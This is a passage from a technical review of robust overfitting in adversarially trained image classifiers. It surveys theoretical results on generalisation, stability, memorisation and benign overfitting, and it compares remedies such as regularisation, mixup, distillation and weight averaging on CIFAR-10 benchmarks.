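Curvature matters less in the formula than in Xu and Zhang's account. When λ is far below the cap, the denominator is close to 2 and λσ² is about ηγ/[2(1 − κ)], which does not contain λ. In a sharper direction, each deviation raises the loss more, but the weights also stay closer to the minimum, and the two effects cancel. In the example, doubling the noise alone raises λσ² from 0.051 to 0.103, whereas quadrupling the curvature alone raises it only to 0.056. Stable curvature before the first drop is at most 38, so a fourfold increase would bring it to at most 152 and raise λσ² by no more than half. Curvature could still matter indirectly if sharper regions also have noisier gradients.

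The second drop in the learning rate is a bigger problem for this explanation. In the example, it reduces λσ² to about a fifth of the value it had just after the first drop, and other stable starting values of λ give much the same ratio. The estimates from the real network also show a sharp fall in the variance term at epoch 150. Yet Xu and Zhang report that robust test accuracy dropped further in the last stage, when it should have risen again if this term dominated robust generalisation. The noise would have had to grow another fivefold just to bring the term back to its earlier level, and Xu and Zhang give figures for noise growth only up to epoch 150.

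Xu and Zhang's batch-size experiment raises a similar difficulty. Larger batches average out more noise, which should shrink the variance term and reduce overfitting. Across batches of 64, 128 and 256 images, curvature changed little and noise fell as batch size grew, but robust test performance deteriorated more with the larger batches. They attribute this to the entropy term, which penalises a narrow cloud. Yet their account of the first drop requires the entropy term to be too small to offset the variance term. Their explanation is hard to refute because it emphasises whichever term moves in the right direction.

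### Assumptions behind the bound

The model treats the robust loss as locally quadratic, so it cannot represent the abrupt changes in the PGD gradient that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues found. They measured an untrained network, so the approximation may be better later in training, but Xu and Zhang omit the remainder from their estimates.

The one-direction formula also requires the Hessian and the noise covariance to commute, that is, to have the same eigenvectors. Otherwise noise in one direction would affect the spread in others. Xu and Zhang checked this condition within the 20 sharpest directions. It held well for adversarial training and AWP but less well late in ordinary training, so the estimated collapse of the cloud there is less certain than the measured collapse in curvature.

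Although twenty directions are very few for a network with about 11 million, Xu and Zhang prove that they are enough to follow changes in the entropy term if the variance in all other directions stays nearly constant. That condition is plausible between drops in the learning rate, but under the stationary formula, a tenfold drop eventually shrinks the variance about tenfold in almost every direction. If all 11 million directions adjusted fully, the entropy term would increase by more than 50,000, while the loss is only around 1, so the complete bound would be too large to be useful for test loss. Xu and Zhang present their estimates as a way to track trends, not as calibrated values of the bound.

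Raw eigenvalues also depend on the scale of the weights, even within one run. In layers followed by batch normalisation, halving the weights quadruples the curvature and the noise variance without changing any prediction. Weight decay can shrink the weights after the learning rate drops, so some of the reported growth may come only from this shrinkage. Measuring curvature relative to the length of each layer's weights would remove this effect.

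### Correlation and intervention

Curvature and gradient noise are associated with poor robustness in many settings. Xu and Zhang found higher curvature and noise, and stronger overfitting, on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Curvature and noise were lower on SVHN. The general pattern also held for TRADES, a 34-layer Wide ResNet, larger images and other learning-rate schedules. Curvature increased with the attack radius up to 12/255, the largest they tried. However, Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting weakens above about 10/255, so higher curvature does not always mean stronger overfitting.

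Many other things change when the learning rate drops, including the network's confidence and how closely it fits its training images, and any of them could produce these correlations. AWP is stronger evidence because it intervenes on the weights directly. But AWP also makes the network fit its training images less closely. Temporal ensembling, soft labels and ReBAT do the same, and they reduce robust overfitting without a weight attack.

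Comparing AWP and ordinary training at checkpoints with the same robust training loss would help separate these effects. If flatness matters in itself, the AWP network should still have lower robust test error. If the two networks are equally robust at every matched training loss, AWP works mainly by limiting how closely the network fits the training data.

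## What has been proved about robust overfitting

Xu and Zhang's PAC-Bayesian account relies on quantities measured in a real network. Most other theorems about robust overfitting concern models simple enough to analyse exactly. Most of these deal with the robust generalisation gap, and only a few address a rise in robust test error during training. Other theorems, however, show that under some conditions a classifier can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data.

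### Robustness can require more data

The earliest of these results concerns the number of training examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a model with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. An example with label y is yθ plus noise, where θ is a vector of length √d and each of the d noise entries is normal with standard deviation σ. In their model, σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

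At this noise level, a single training example is enough for ordinary classification. A linear classifier that uses yx as its weights has a clean error of at most 1% with high probability. For an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, Schmidt and colleagues proved two further results:

- The average of yx over n examples gives a robust error of at most 1% if n is at least a constant times ε²√d. This holds for radii from d^(−1/4)/4 up to 1/4.
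- If θ is random and n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, which is no better than guessing.

At a fixed radius, the number of examples therefore has to grow roughly as √d, whatever the network or training method.

The rate follows from how much an ℓ∞ attacker can reduce a linear classifier's margin, which is ε‖w‖₁. Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1, and σ = 5. Weights learned from one example are mostly noise, with an average absolute size of about 4.1. The margin on new examples averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the clean error is about 0.004%. But an attacker with ε = 0.25 can reduce the margin by about 10,200, so the robust error is about 53%. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The attacker can then reduce the margin by only about 5,400, and the robust error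 falls to about 0.03%.

The result depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1, as a rough model of the nearly black-and-white digits in MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1.

These theorems do not involve training time. The lower bound applies equally to the best and the final checkpoint, so it can explain why robust test error is high but not why it rises during training. Schmidt and colleagues motivated their work with a CIFAR-10 network that fitted its attacked training images almost completely but reached only 47% robust test accuracy. They used "overfitting" to mean this gap between robust training and test accuracy.

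### Noisy labels and the law of robustness

Label noise can also lead to a gap. The law of robustness is a family of theorems about how smooth a function can be (how small its Lipschitz constant can be) if it fits noisy data closely. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects this law to robust generalisation for regression with squared loss.

Let s² be the part of the test loss that no function can remove because the labels are noisy. Let E be the clean training loss, K the function's Lipschitz constant and ρ the attack radius. An attack can change each output by at most Kρ, so the robust training loss is at most (√E + Kρ)². The robust test loss is at least s². Therefore

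robust gap ≥ s² − (√E + Kρ)²

With s² = 0.25, E = 0.04 and Kρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. If Kρ is 0.3, the lower bound is zero, so it does not guarantee a positive gap.

As training lowers E with K unchanged, the guaranteed gap grows only because training loss falls, so test loss could stay level or even fall. The result also requires noisy labels and a smooth function, but Liu and colleagues' estimates of the Lipschitz constant grew throughout adversarial training.

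The link to the law itself is not very informative about images. More and colleagues found that the required Lipschitz constant still grows at least as fast as n^(1/d) when they considered all functions of a given smoothness together. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the number of examples barely affects this bound. When they restricted the analysis to functions with small loss, the bound also depended on the attack radius.

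### Stability and the term that grows with training

Stability theorems take training time into account. They compare two runs on training sets that differ in one example. If the final weights are close, no single example had much influence, and the generalisation gap must be small.

Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the weights, and two training runs each take T steps at learning rate η on n examples, only one of which differs between the runs. The runs then use the same example in all but about one of every n steps. When the loss is convex and smooth, a step on the same example never moves the two sets of weights further apart, so only steps on different examples can. The expected distance between the final weights is at most about 2LηT/n, which is small when n is large.

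Even if the clean loss is smooth, the attacked loss has the unstable gradients described earlier, so the same image can push the two runs in different directions. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, gave an upper bound of order Lη√T + LηT/n on the distance between the runs. They also constructed convex, differentiable losses for which adversarial training with stochastic gradient descent reaches a distance of order min(1, T/n)·η√T + ηT/n. The √T term is absent for smooth losses, and they concluded that adversarial training is less stable than ordinary training. They proposed adding noise to the weights and inputs, which keeps training away from kinks in the loss.

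Their upper bound does not contain the attack radius. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, objected that it stays the same as ε approaches zero, when adversarial training turns into ordinary training. They assumed that changing an image by ε changes the loss gradient with respect to the weights by at most εK. Each shared step can then separate the two runs by up to 2εKη, and for a convex loss

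gap ≤ LηT(2εK + 2L/n)

The first term in the brackets comes from the attack and grows with every step. Adding a standard bound on how far training still is from the lowest training loss gives a limit on the excess robust test loss:

LηT(2εK + 2L/n) + D²/(ηT) + L²η

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The middle term shrinks as training continues and the first one grows, so the sum falls and then rises. Take L = D = 1, n = 50,000 and an invented value of 0.01 for 2εK. The sum is smallest when ηT is about 10. Without an attack, the minimum comes at about 158, so the attack brings the best stopping time forward about sixteenfold.

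A rising upper bound is consistent with robust overfitting but does not prove that the test loss rises. Xiao and colleagues also gave a lower bound, of order εKη√T + LηT/n, but it applies to the distance between the weights of two networks, which can be large even when their errors are similar. The attack term in the upper bound also does not depend on n, the number of training examples. For a network of fixed size with bounded weights, the true gap goes to zero as n grows, so the upper bound must be very loose when n is large.

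The bound also fits the timing poorly. When the learning rate varies, ηT becomes the sum of the rates over all steps. In the ResNet-18 log described earlier, about 96% of this sum had accumulated before the rate fell at epoch 100. The bound allows most of the gap to open by then, but the gap was 0.1 points at epoch 98, and nearly all of it opened while the last 4% of the sum accumulated.

Xiao and colleagues tested perturbation radii from 2/255 to 10/255 at a fixed learning rate of 0.01. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, as their bound suggests, but many other explanations also predict this.

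A later stability analysis, *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, avoids such assumptions about the attacked loss and attributes robust overfitting to the sign function in PGD. If a gradient entry changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the attack takes a full-size step in the opposite direction along that coordinate, so nearly identical networks can face quite different attacks. However, Rice and colleagues also observed robust overfitting with an ℓ2 attack, which rescales the gradient without taking signs, so the sign function cannot be a necessary cause. The stability analysis does find similar instability in a wide family of PGD-like attacks.

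### A clean rule with memorised balls

In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2025) study why adversarially trained networks classify clean test images and attacked training images well but fail on attacked test images. They call this clean generalisation and robust overfitting, so "robust overfitting" here means the gap between accuracy on attacked training images and accuracy on attacked test images.

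They constructed a classifier with exactly these properties. It needs three assumptions: the inputs are bounded, inputs of opposite classes are more than 2δ apart, where δ is the attack radius, and there is a network of moderate size that classifies clean inputs accurately but is not robust. The new classifier works as follows:

- If an input lies within δ of a training example, output that example's label.
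- Otherwise, output the answer of the clean network.

An attack on a training example cannot leave the ball of radius δ around it, so robust training error is zero. Balls around examples of opposite classes do not overlap, so their labels never conflict. A clean test input that falls inside a ball also gets the right answer, because no input of the opposite class is that close to the training example. Attacked test inputs mostly fall outside the balls, where the clean network is as vulnerable as before.

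This is robust memorisation in its purest form, and it is fairly cheap. For each training example, a network needs to compute the input's distance r from the example and switch on the stored label when r is at most δ. Two ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, can approximate the switch:

1 − [ReLU(r − δ) − ReLU(r − δ − s)]/s

This equals 1 up to distance δ and falls to 0 at δ + s, where s can be arbitrarily small. Each ball needs roughly D parameters for inputs with D entries. With N training examples, the whole classifier needs poly(D) + Õ(ND) parameters. The first term is the size of the clean network, which is polynomial in D, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

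A robust classifier can require a far larger network than a memorising one. Li and Li proved that, for some data distribution satisfying all three assumptions, every ReLU network whose size is less than exponential in D has a robust test error above a fixed constant. If training tends towards the smaller solution, it will find the memorising classifier rather than the robust one.

That last step is a conjecture, because neither theorem involves training. The exponential bound is for a worst-case distribution, and nobody has shown that photographs resemble it. The parameter counts also don't closely match real networks. For CIFAR-10, ND is about 154 million, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and still overfits. The construction gives a sufficient size, so real networks may memorise with fewer parameters, for instance by sharing features between examples. Many of them also stop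 well short of memorising every example, as in the ResNet-18 log.

Li and Li's experiments support the idea that robust fitting takes extra capacity. They trained 34-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and robust training accuracy rose from 64.2% at width factor 1 to 99.6% at width factor 10. On MNIST, small networks could learn an accurate classifier from clean images, but after adversarial training they predicted the same class for every image.

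### Three phases of learning

In a second analysis, Li and Li asked whether gradient descent arrives at such a memorising solution. Each input consists of patches, one of which contains the signal yαw*, where w* is a fixed unit vector and α is the signal's strength. The other patches contain random noise perpendicular to w*. A small convolutional network applies each filter to every patch, raises the result to an odd power q and adds up the outputs. Training minimises a mixture of the losses on clean and attacked inputs.

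Let U measure how strongly the filters respond to w*, and V how strongly they respond to the noise in a particular input, counted as positive when it favours the correct label. Up to a constant factor, the margin is

α^q·U + V on a clean input, and (α − δ)^q·U + V under attack.

Training goes through three phases:

1. The network learns the signal. The larger the response to w* already is, the faster it grows, until α^q·U is large enough to classify clean inputs correctly.
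2. The signal stalls. Clean inputs now have a small loss and no longer push U upwards. Attacked inputs still have a large loss, but the attack has removed nearly all of their signal, so they hardly push it either.
3. The network memorises noise. The only remaining way to reduce the attacked loss is to raise V for each training input.

With q = 3, Li and Li's estimates imply that memorising the noise takes about N·SNR³ times as long as learning the signal. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the length of the signal patch divided by the typical length of a noise patch. The factor N appears because every example contains the signal, but each noise pattern appears in only one example.

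Suppose α = 10, δ = 9, q = 3 and U = 0.005. The signal contributes 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 to the margin of a clean input but only 0.005 under attack. If the network has memorised enough noise to add 3 to the margin of a training input, it classifies that input correctly with or without the attack. The noise in a test input is new and might add or subtract 0.1. The clean margin is then between 4.9 and 5.1, while the margin under attack is positive about half the time.

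Li and Li proved that, with high probability as the dimension grows, clean test error and robust training error approach zero while robust test error is at least about 50%, the error rate of random guessing between two classes.

They also trained such a network on 20 synthetic examples with one signal patch and one noise patch, each with 100 entries. It reached 100% robust training accuracy, 98.5% clean test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. The results show the expected gap, but the experiment used δ = α = 10, whereas the theory requires δ to be smaller than α. At δ = α, the attack can erase the signal completely. A network guessing without the signal would still be right about half the time, so the attack used for testing probably disturbed the noise patch as well.

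### How much the attack assumptions matter

The result depends mainly on two assumptions about the attack. The first is that during training it can change only the signal patch, and only along w*. The second is that its radius is δ = α(1 − 1/(√d·polylog(d))), where d is now the number of entries per patch and polylog(d) is a power of log d. If d = 100 and we ignore the logarithmic factor, a tenth of the signal remains after the attack. Because the signal is cubed, its contribution to the margin falls to a thousandth of its original value.

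The attack in this model never perturbs the noise patches, so the network can rely on memorised noise without risk. A real attack perturbs every pixel that affects the output. Because the signal in this model is stronger than the noise, an attack of the same radius could erase an entire noise patch if it were allowed to perturb one. Memorisation would then be much harder, and the proof does not cover that case.

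The near-erasure of usable signal is also hard to reconcile with results on photographs. Rice and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network classified more than half of the attacked test images correctly, where guessing would get 10%, so a good deal of usable signal survives an attack at 8/255.

The two halves of Li and Li's work also explain the gap differently. In the patch model, a tiny network can be robust. If it responds only to w*, it classifies every input correctly under the permitted attack, because some signal always remains and the noise is perpendicular to it. The failure in this model comes from how gradient descent learns and does not depend on the exponential lower bound.

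The theorem describes the end of training and does not establish that robust test error was ever lower. Because the attack leaves almost no signal, the network may never have been robust on test data. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, raised a similar objection to an earlier version of Li and Li's work, noting that it could not explain why a network loses robustness it had already acquired.

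### Very wide networks under long training

Fu and Wang's theorem concerns how robustness is lost as training continues. They studied fully connected networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In this limit, the weights change so little during training that the network's output is approximately a linear function of them. A fixed matrix Θ, the neural tangent kernel, then describes how much a training step on one example changes the output on another.

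A fixed attack radius would make the mathematics difficult because of the boundary. Fu and Wang removed the boundary and let the attack follow the gradient of the loss for a fixed time, with its own learning rate controlling its strength. For squared loss, the attack then simply magnifies the errors. If r lists the network's errors on the clean training examples, its errors on the attacked ones are Ar, where A is a matrix that depends on the attack. Training changes r at the rate

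dr/dt = −ΘAr

Without an attack, A is the identity matrix. The attack therefore changes which errors shrink first, but all of them still shrink to zero. The weights move only along a fixed set of directions, one for each training example and output, and only one combination of these fits all the labels exactly, so training with and without attacks must end at the same network.

Fu and Wang call this degeneration. Early on, adversarial training follows a different path from ordinary training and can make the network more robust. If it continues for long enough, the difference fades and the robustness disappears. Robust test error therefore actually rises, provided that the network was more robust early on.

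The proof's main weakness is its modified attack. The attack's perturbation is proportional to the remaining error, so it vanishes as the network fits the clean data, unless the attack's learning rate grows to compensate. PGD's steps do not shrink with the gradient, so its perturbation usually ends at or near the boundary of the allowed set. An infinitely wide network trained against PGD might therefore not degenerate.

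Real networks lose less robustness than the theorem predicts, at least in runs of ordinary length. Rice and colleagues' final CIFAR-10 network still withstood almost half of the attacks, whereas PGD fools an ordinarily trained network on nearly every image. In Chengyu Dong and colleagues' thousand-epoch runs, robust error began to fall again.

Fu and Wang also designed Adv-NTK, a training algorithm for infinitely wide networks that directly optimises the part of the formula due to the attack. It made these networks about as robust as adversarially trained networks of finite width. They took this result as support for their theory, but the experiment does not test whether long adversarial training turns into ordinary training.

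### Harm from a perfect fit without noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) showed in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that fitting the training data exactly, known as interpolation, can reduce robustness even when every label is correct, so there is no noise to fit.

In their regression model, the true output is a linear function θ*·x of random Gaussian inputs, and there are more input dimensions than training examples. Ridge regression fits the data with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector. As λ approaches zero, its solution approaches the shortest weight vector that fits every training example exactly. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the same vector. Using a positive λ has much the same effect as stopping gradient descent early.

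The attacker may change the input only in directions perpendicular to θ*, so the true output stays the same. Let a be the squared error of the learned weights along θ*, and b their squared length in the perpendicular directions. The clean loss is a + b, and the robust loss at radius ε is

a + (1 + ε²)b + √((8ε²/π)·b(a + b))

Under attack, the perpendicular part adds more to the loss. More regularisation reduces b and increases a. This trade-off can lower the robust loss, but it does not lower the clean loss, which is lowest at the exact fit.

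The next table applies Donhauser and colleagues' formulas to a case with twice as many dimensions as examples, no noise and ε = 0.4.

| Penalty λ | Error along θ*, a | Perpendicular part, b | Clean loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.104 | 0.604 | 0.780 |
| 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |

The table's rows, read from top to bottom, look like a training run, with clean loss falling throughout while robust loss falls and then rises. This theorem resembles the CIFAR-10 curve more closely than the others here do, because clean error on CIFAR-10 also kept falling as robustness declined.

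However, the model in the regression theorem is trained without attacks. Ordinary adversarial training prevents linear regression from fitting the data exactly, so Donhauser and colleagues studied adversarial training in classification instead. For logistic regression trained against ℓ∞ attacks, they proved that the classifier fitting all attacked training examples with the widest margin is less robust than a regularised one. In simulations with eight times as many dimensions as examples, early stopping improved both robust and clean error, whereas in most of Rice and colleagues' runs it did not improve clean error.

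Both theorems cover linear models and one particular estimator that fits the training data exactly. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) notes that they do not rule out more robust estimators that also fit the data exactly.

Noise may still be decisive in other settings. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) analyses linear regression in conditions where the shortest exact fit has almost no clean test loss, even with noisy labels. The fit is still very vulnerable to attack because it fits the noise. This result also concerns training without attacks. It does not contradict the noiseless theorem, because the exact fit in the table above still has a clean loss of 0.5.

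### When overfitting is harmless

Statisticians call overfitting benign when a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. The question here is whether this can happen under adversarial training.

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit wrong training labels and still have nearly the lowest possible clean and robust error. Their result applies to data that form two clusters and to moderate perturbations.

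Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, extended the result to a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to set how much each patch counts. They note that their analysis, unlike that of Chen and colleagues, does not require the distance between the clusters to grow with the dimension.

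Their data resemble Li and Li's. One of M patches carries a signal of length μ, which points in one direction for the first class and in a perpendicular direction for the second. The other patches are noise. The attacker may change each patch by up to τ. With N training examples, a target training loss of κ and attention matrices of width h, the outcome depends on two conditions:

| Attack radius τ | Condition on signal and data | Result |
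|---|---|---|
| At most of order μ/log h | N·SNR² at least of constant order | Attention learns to find the signal; overfitting is harmless |
| Above order μ/log h, up to order μ | N·SNR² at least of order 1/κ | Attention stays uniform and the network acts as a linear model; overfitting is harmless, but training takes M times as long |
| At least μ | None | Every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% |

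In the first two cases, the robust training loss falls to κ, and for some constant C the robust test error is at most

exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − τ/μ)²)

where d is the number of entries per patch. If C·d·SNR² is 10, the bound is 0.005% without an attack and 8% at τ = μ/2.

The constants in "of order μ" matter. The two signals are perpendicular, so their midpoint is μ/√2, or about 0.71μ, from each. An attacker with that radius can make the two classes indistinguishable, which gives every classifier a robust error of at least 50%. The bound above can therefore hold only for smaller radii, and overfitting must stop being harmless well before τ = μ.

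Jiaming Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on 2 to 22 synthetic examples with signal-to-noise ratios from 0.16 to 16. A boundary of the predicted form, where N·SNR² is constant, separated high from low robust test accuracy. They reported similar results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet after adding noise to the images. But the basic attack had a radius of only 0.05μ, so these experiments provide little evidence about strong attacks.

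Like most of the others, these theorems describe the end of training. They still limit robust overfitting, because the rise in robust test error from the best checkpoint to the final one cannot exceed the final error. If the final error is close to zero, any rise must have been small.

The comparison with Li and Li suggests that the attack radius matters more than the amount of noise. Their signal is also strong, with a signal-to-noise ratio that grows with the dimension, but their attack removes nearly all of it, while the attacks in the harmless cases leave a substantial part. The networks and permitted attacks also differ, so it would be cleaner to train one network on one patch model and increase only the radius. The theorems suggest that robust test error should stay low until the radius reaches some fraction of the signal's length, then rise steeply. Recording this error throughout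 each run would also show whether the harmful cases involve a rise during training or only a gap.

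## Regularisation, weight averaging and distillation

A remedy for robust overfitting can lower the robust test error of the best checkpoint, stop the error from rising afterwards, or both. Only a lower best error improves on early stopping. In 2020, Rice and colleagues found that the standard remedies for overfitting did not improve on early stopping by themselves. Within about a year, other researchers found combinations that did, several of which average the network's weights over training.

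### Penalties, cutout and mixup

Rice and colleagues tested two penalties and two ways of altering the training images. An ℓ1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss. An ℓ2 penalty, the usual form of weight decay, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights. Cutout blanks out a random square in each image. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 70% dog and 30% cat has the label (0.7, 0.3). When mixup's parameter α is small, most blends are close to one of the two originals.

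The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the best setting found for each method. Figures are robust test errors in per cent under ten-step PGD, except the rise, which is in percentage points.

| Method | Setting | Best | Final | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 1,000 validation images | 46.7 | 46.9 | – |
| ℓ1 penalty | λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 48.6 | 53.0 ± 0.39 | 4.4 |
| ℓ2 penalty | λ = 5 × 10⁻³ or 5 × 10⁻² | 46.4 | 55.2 ± 0.4 | 8.8 |
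| Cutout | Squares 14 pixels wide | 46.7 | 48.8 ± 0.79 | 2.1 |
| Mixup | α = 1.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 ± 1.32 | 2.8 |

The final error for the ℓ2 penalty is probably 55.2%, not the 51.4% in the preprint's appendix. The ICML version of Rice and colleagues' paper gives 55.2% in its table, text and a figure caption. The appendix row with 51.4% also lists a rise of 8.8 points, which is 55.2 minus 46.4. However, the text describes ℓ2 as the best of the penalties, which would be true at 51.4% but not at 55.2%, because the ℓ1 run ended at 53.0%.

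The ℓ1 runs show why penalties failed. Rice and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, each ten times the last. With the two weaker penalties, the network fitted its training images closely and robust test error still rose. With the two stronger penalties, the rise disappeared and the training and test curves coincided, but only because the network could no longer fit even the training images well. Very strong ℓ2 penalties had the same effect. A finer search between the second and third strengths might have found a better compromise, but the best ℓ1 checkpoint was about two points worse than the best checkpoint from ordinary training.

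Cutout and mixup reduced the rise in robust error more than the penalties did, and their final errors were about two points higher than with early stopping. Part of the remaining rise is noise. If a flat curve fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1.32 points, as mixup's did, the lowest of 100 values will be about 3.3 points below the average, which is more than the measured rise of 2.8. Rice and colleagues observed that mixup's error declined over training, apart from the fluctuations. For cutout, the same calculation gives about 2.0 points, close to the measured 2.1, so the evidence that it still overfits comes from its learning curves. These worsened steadily at every square size from 2 to 20 pixels, though less with larger squares.

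None of the four methods clearly improved the best checkpoint. The lowest robust error among their best checkpoints was 46.3%, which is within the sampling error of ordinary training's 46.7%. Mixup's results are also noisy, which makes its minimum error misleadingly low. By the end of training, mixup had raised clean error to 23.3%, compared with 18.2% for the early-stopped network.

### Smoothing the outputs and the weights

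Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined two methods that Rice and colleagues had not tried. One makes the network's outputs less extreme by training it on another network's predictions. The other averages its weights. (Tianlong Chen, who led this work, is not the Chen of the theorem on adversarially trained linear classifiers.)

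The first method is self-training, a form of distillation in which the teacher has the same architecture as the student. According to AI-Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, a summary of the paper, the loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

1. the ordinary adversarial training loss, with the dataset's labels
2. a penalty for differing from the predictions of an adversarially trained teacher
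3. a penalty for differing from the predictions of a teacher trained on clean images.

Distillation commonly softens the teacher's predictions by dividing its class scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities. Scores of (4, 2, 0) give probabilities of about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) at a temperature of 1 and (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) at a temperature of 2. Training on the second set does much less to push a student towards very high confidence in the first class.

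The second method, stochastic weight averaging, keeps a plain average w̄ of the weights from n points in training and adds the current weights w to it:

w̄ ← (n·w̄ + w)/(n + 1)

With n = 9, the new weights count for one tenth. Unlike ReBAT's average, this one has no effect on the training updates.

Chen and colleagues reported that the combination improved robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 percentage points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points across five datasets, two norms and three training methods. The robust gains are probably measured against early stopping, which is also the baseline on their code page. They are too small to be gains over the final checkpoint of ordinary training, because removing that checkpoint's rise of five to eight points in robust error would have improved it by far more.

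On that reading, the combination lowers the best robust error only modestly and helps clean accuracy more. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* notes that early stopping gives up the clean accuracy that later training would add. A network that no longer loses robustness late in training can keep those gains.

Other experiments separate the effects of the two methods. Chengyu Dong and colleagues used soft labels, which they related to Chen and colleagues' distillation. These labels removed most of the later rise in error and reduced the lowest error reached during training by 1.7 points. Distillation therefore mainly reduces the later rise.

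Weight averaging, by contrast, lowered the best error by 2.4 points in the ReBAT experiments with the usual tenfold drop in the learning rate, but the error then rose slightly more than it did in ordinary training.

Self-training also leaves some need for early stopping, because an overfitted teacher passes the problem on to its student, as Lee and Chung found.

*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a later method that needs no separate teacher. The soft labels come from a network whose weights are a running average of the student's own, and they are mixed with the original labels so that the true class remains the most probable. If the averaged network gives an image of a cat probabilities of 0.3 for cat and 0.6 for dog, an equal mixture with the original label gives 0.65 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The mixed label still favours cat but also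 reflects the image's resemblance to a dog.

### Why augmentation needed averaging

Rice and colleagues found that cutout and mixup, two forms of data augmentation, did not improve on early stopping, and two other groups reached similar conclusions about augmentation. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) later showed in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that augmentation could help if combined with weight averaging.

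They used the same kind of running average as ReBAT, in which the old average keeps a share τ at each update. With τ = 0.999, weights from 1,000 updates ago count about 37% as much as the latest ones. In their runs, 1,000 updates took about ten epochs, while training continued for more than 130 epochs after the learning rate dropped. The average therefore soon consists almost entirely of weights from the period in which an ordinary run overfits, which explains why averaging alone does not prevent the rise. Robust accuracy with the averaged weights also declined after the learning rate dropped, but more slowly than without averaging.

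Rebuffi and colleagues reasoned that averaging would help more if the later weights were no worse than the earlier ones. They trained 28-layer Wide ResNets with TRADES on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs and compared several augmentations. The baseline pads each image by four pixels on every side, then takes a random crop of the original size. CutMix replaces part of an image with part of another.

Without weight averaging, robust accuracy fell late in training with the baseline and with cutout, but not with mixup or CutMix. CutMix's best checkpoint was no better than the baseline's under 40-step PGD, and mixup's was clearly worse. These findings agree with the 2020 results. With weight averaging, however, robust accuracy increased throughout training for mixup and CutMix.

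The next table gives robust errors in per cent under a strong mixture of attacks that includes parts of AutoAttack. The figure for CutMix without averaging is derived from Rebuffi and colleagues' comparison of two networks. All the networks were stopped early using validation images, so the table shows only the effect on the best checkpoint.

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Improvement |
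|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 50.3 | 7.5 |
| Padding and cropping | 46.3 | 45.6 | 0.8 |
| CutMix | 47.5 | 42.5 | 5.0 |

CutMix alone was about a point worse than the baseline, and weight averaging alone improved the baseline by less than a point, but together they lowered the error by 3.8 points. The combination fairly clearly works because CutMix prevents the later rise in error, which makes many late checkpoints good enough to average, and averaging them then lowers the error.

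The first row does not fit this explanation well. Training without augmentation should overfit the most, yet averaging improved it by 7.5 points, more than it improved CutMix. Averaging may have another benefit there, such as smoothing noisy checkpoints.

Rebuffi and colleagues explained the improvement with CutMix by comparing weight averaging to an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. If a network's output changes almost linearly between two nearby settings of its weights, averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the predictions. An ensemble helps when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. Three checkpoints from one CutMix run had about the same robust accuracy on 10,000 test images, but each misclassified an average of 888 images that the other two got right.

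These differences don't automatically produce a gain, because an attacker can look for one perturbation that fools the averaged network. But combining the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks lowered the error from 47.5% to 43.7%. Weight averaging reached 42.5% with a single training run.

A longer average always helped with CutMix, but the baseline did best with τ = 0.9925, which corresponds to a memory of only about one and a half epochs. Longer averages of the baseline included too many overfitted weights.

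The type of augmentation also mattered. With weight averaging, mixup lowered the baseline's error by only 0.9 points, and it worked best at α = 0.2, where most blends are close to an original image. Cutout and CutMix worked best with squares 20 pixels wide, which cover about 39% of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggested that blending destroys fine detail that robust networks need, while cutting and pasting preserves it within each piece.

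The benefit of CutMix over the baseline, with averaging in both cases, varied with the network and dataset:

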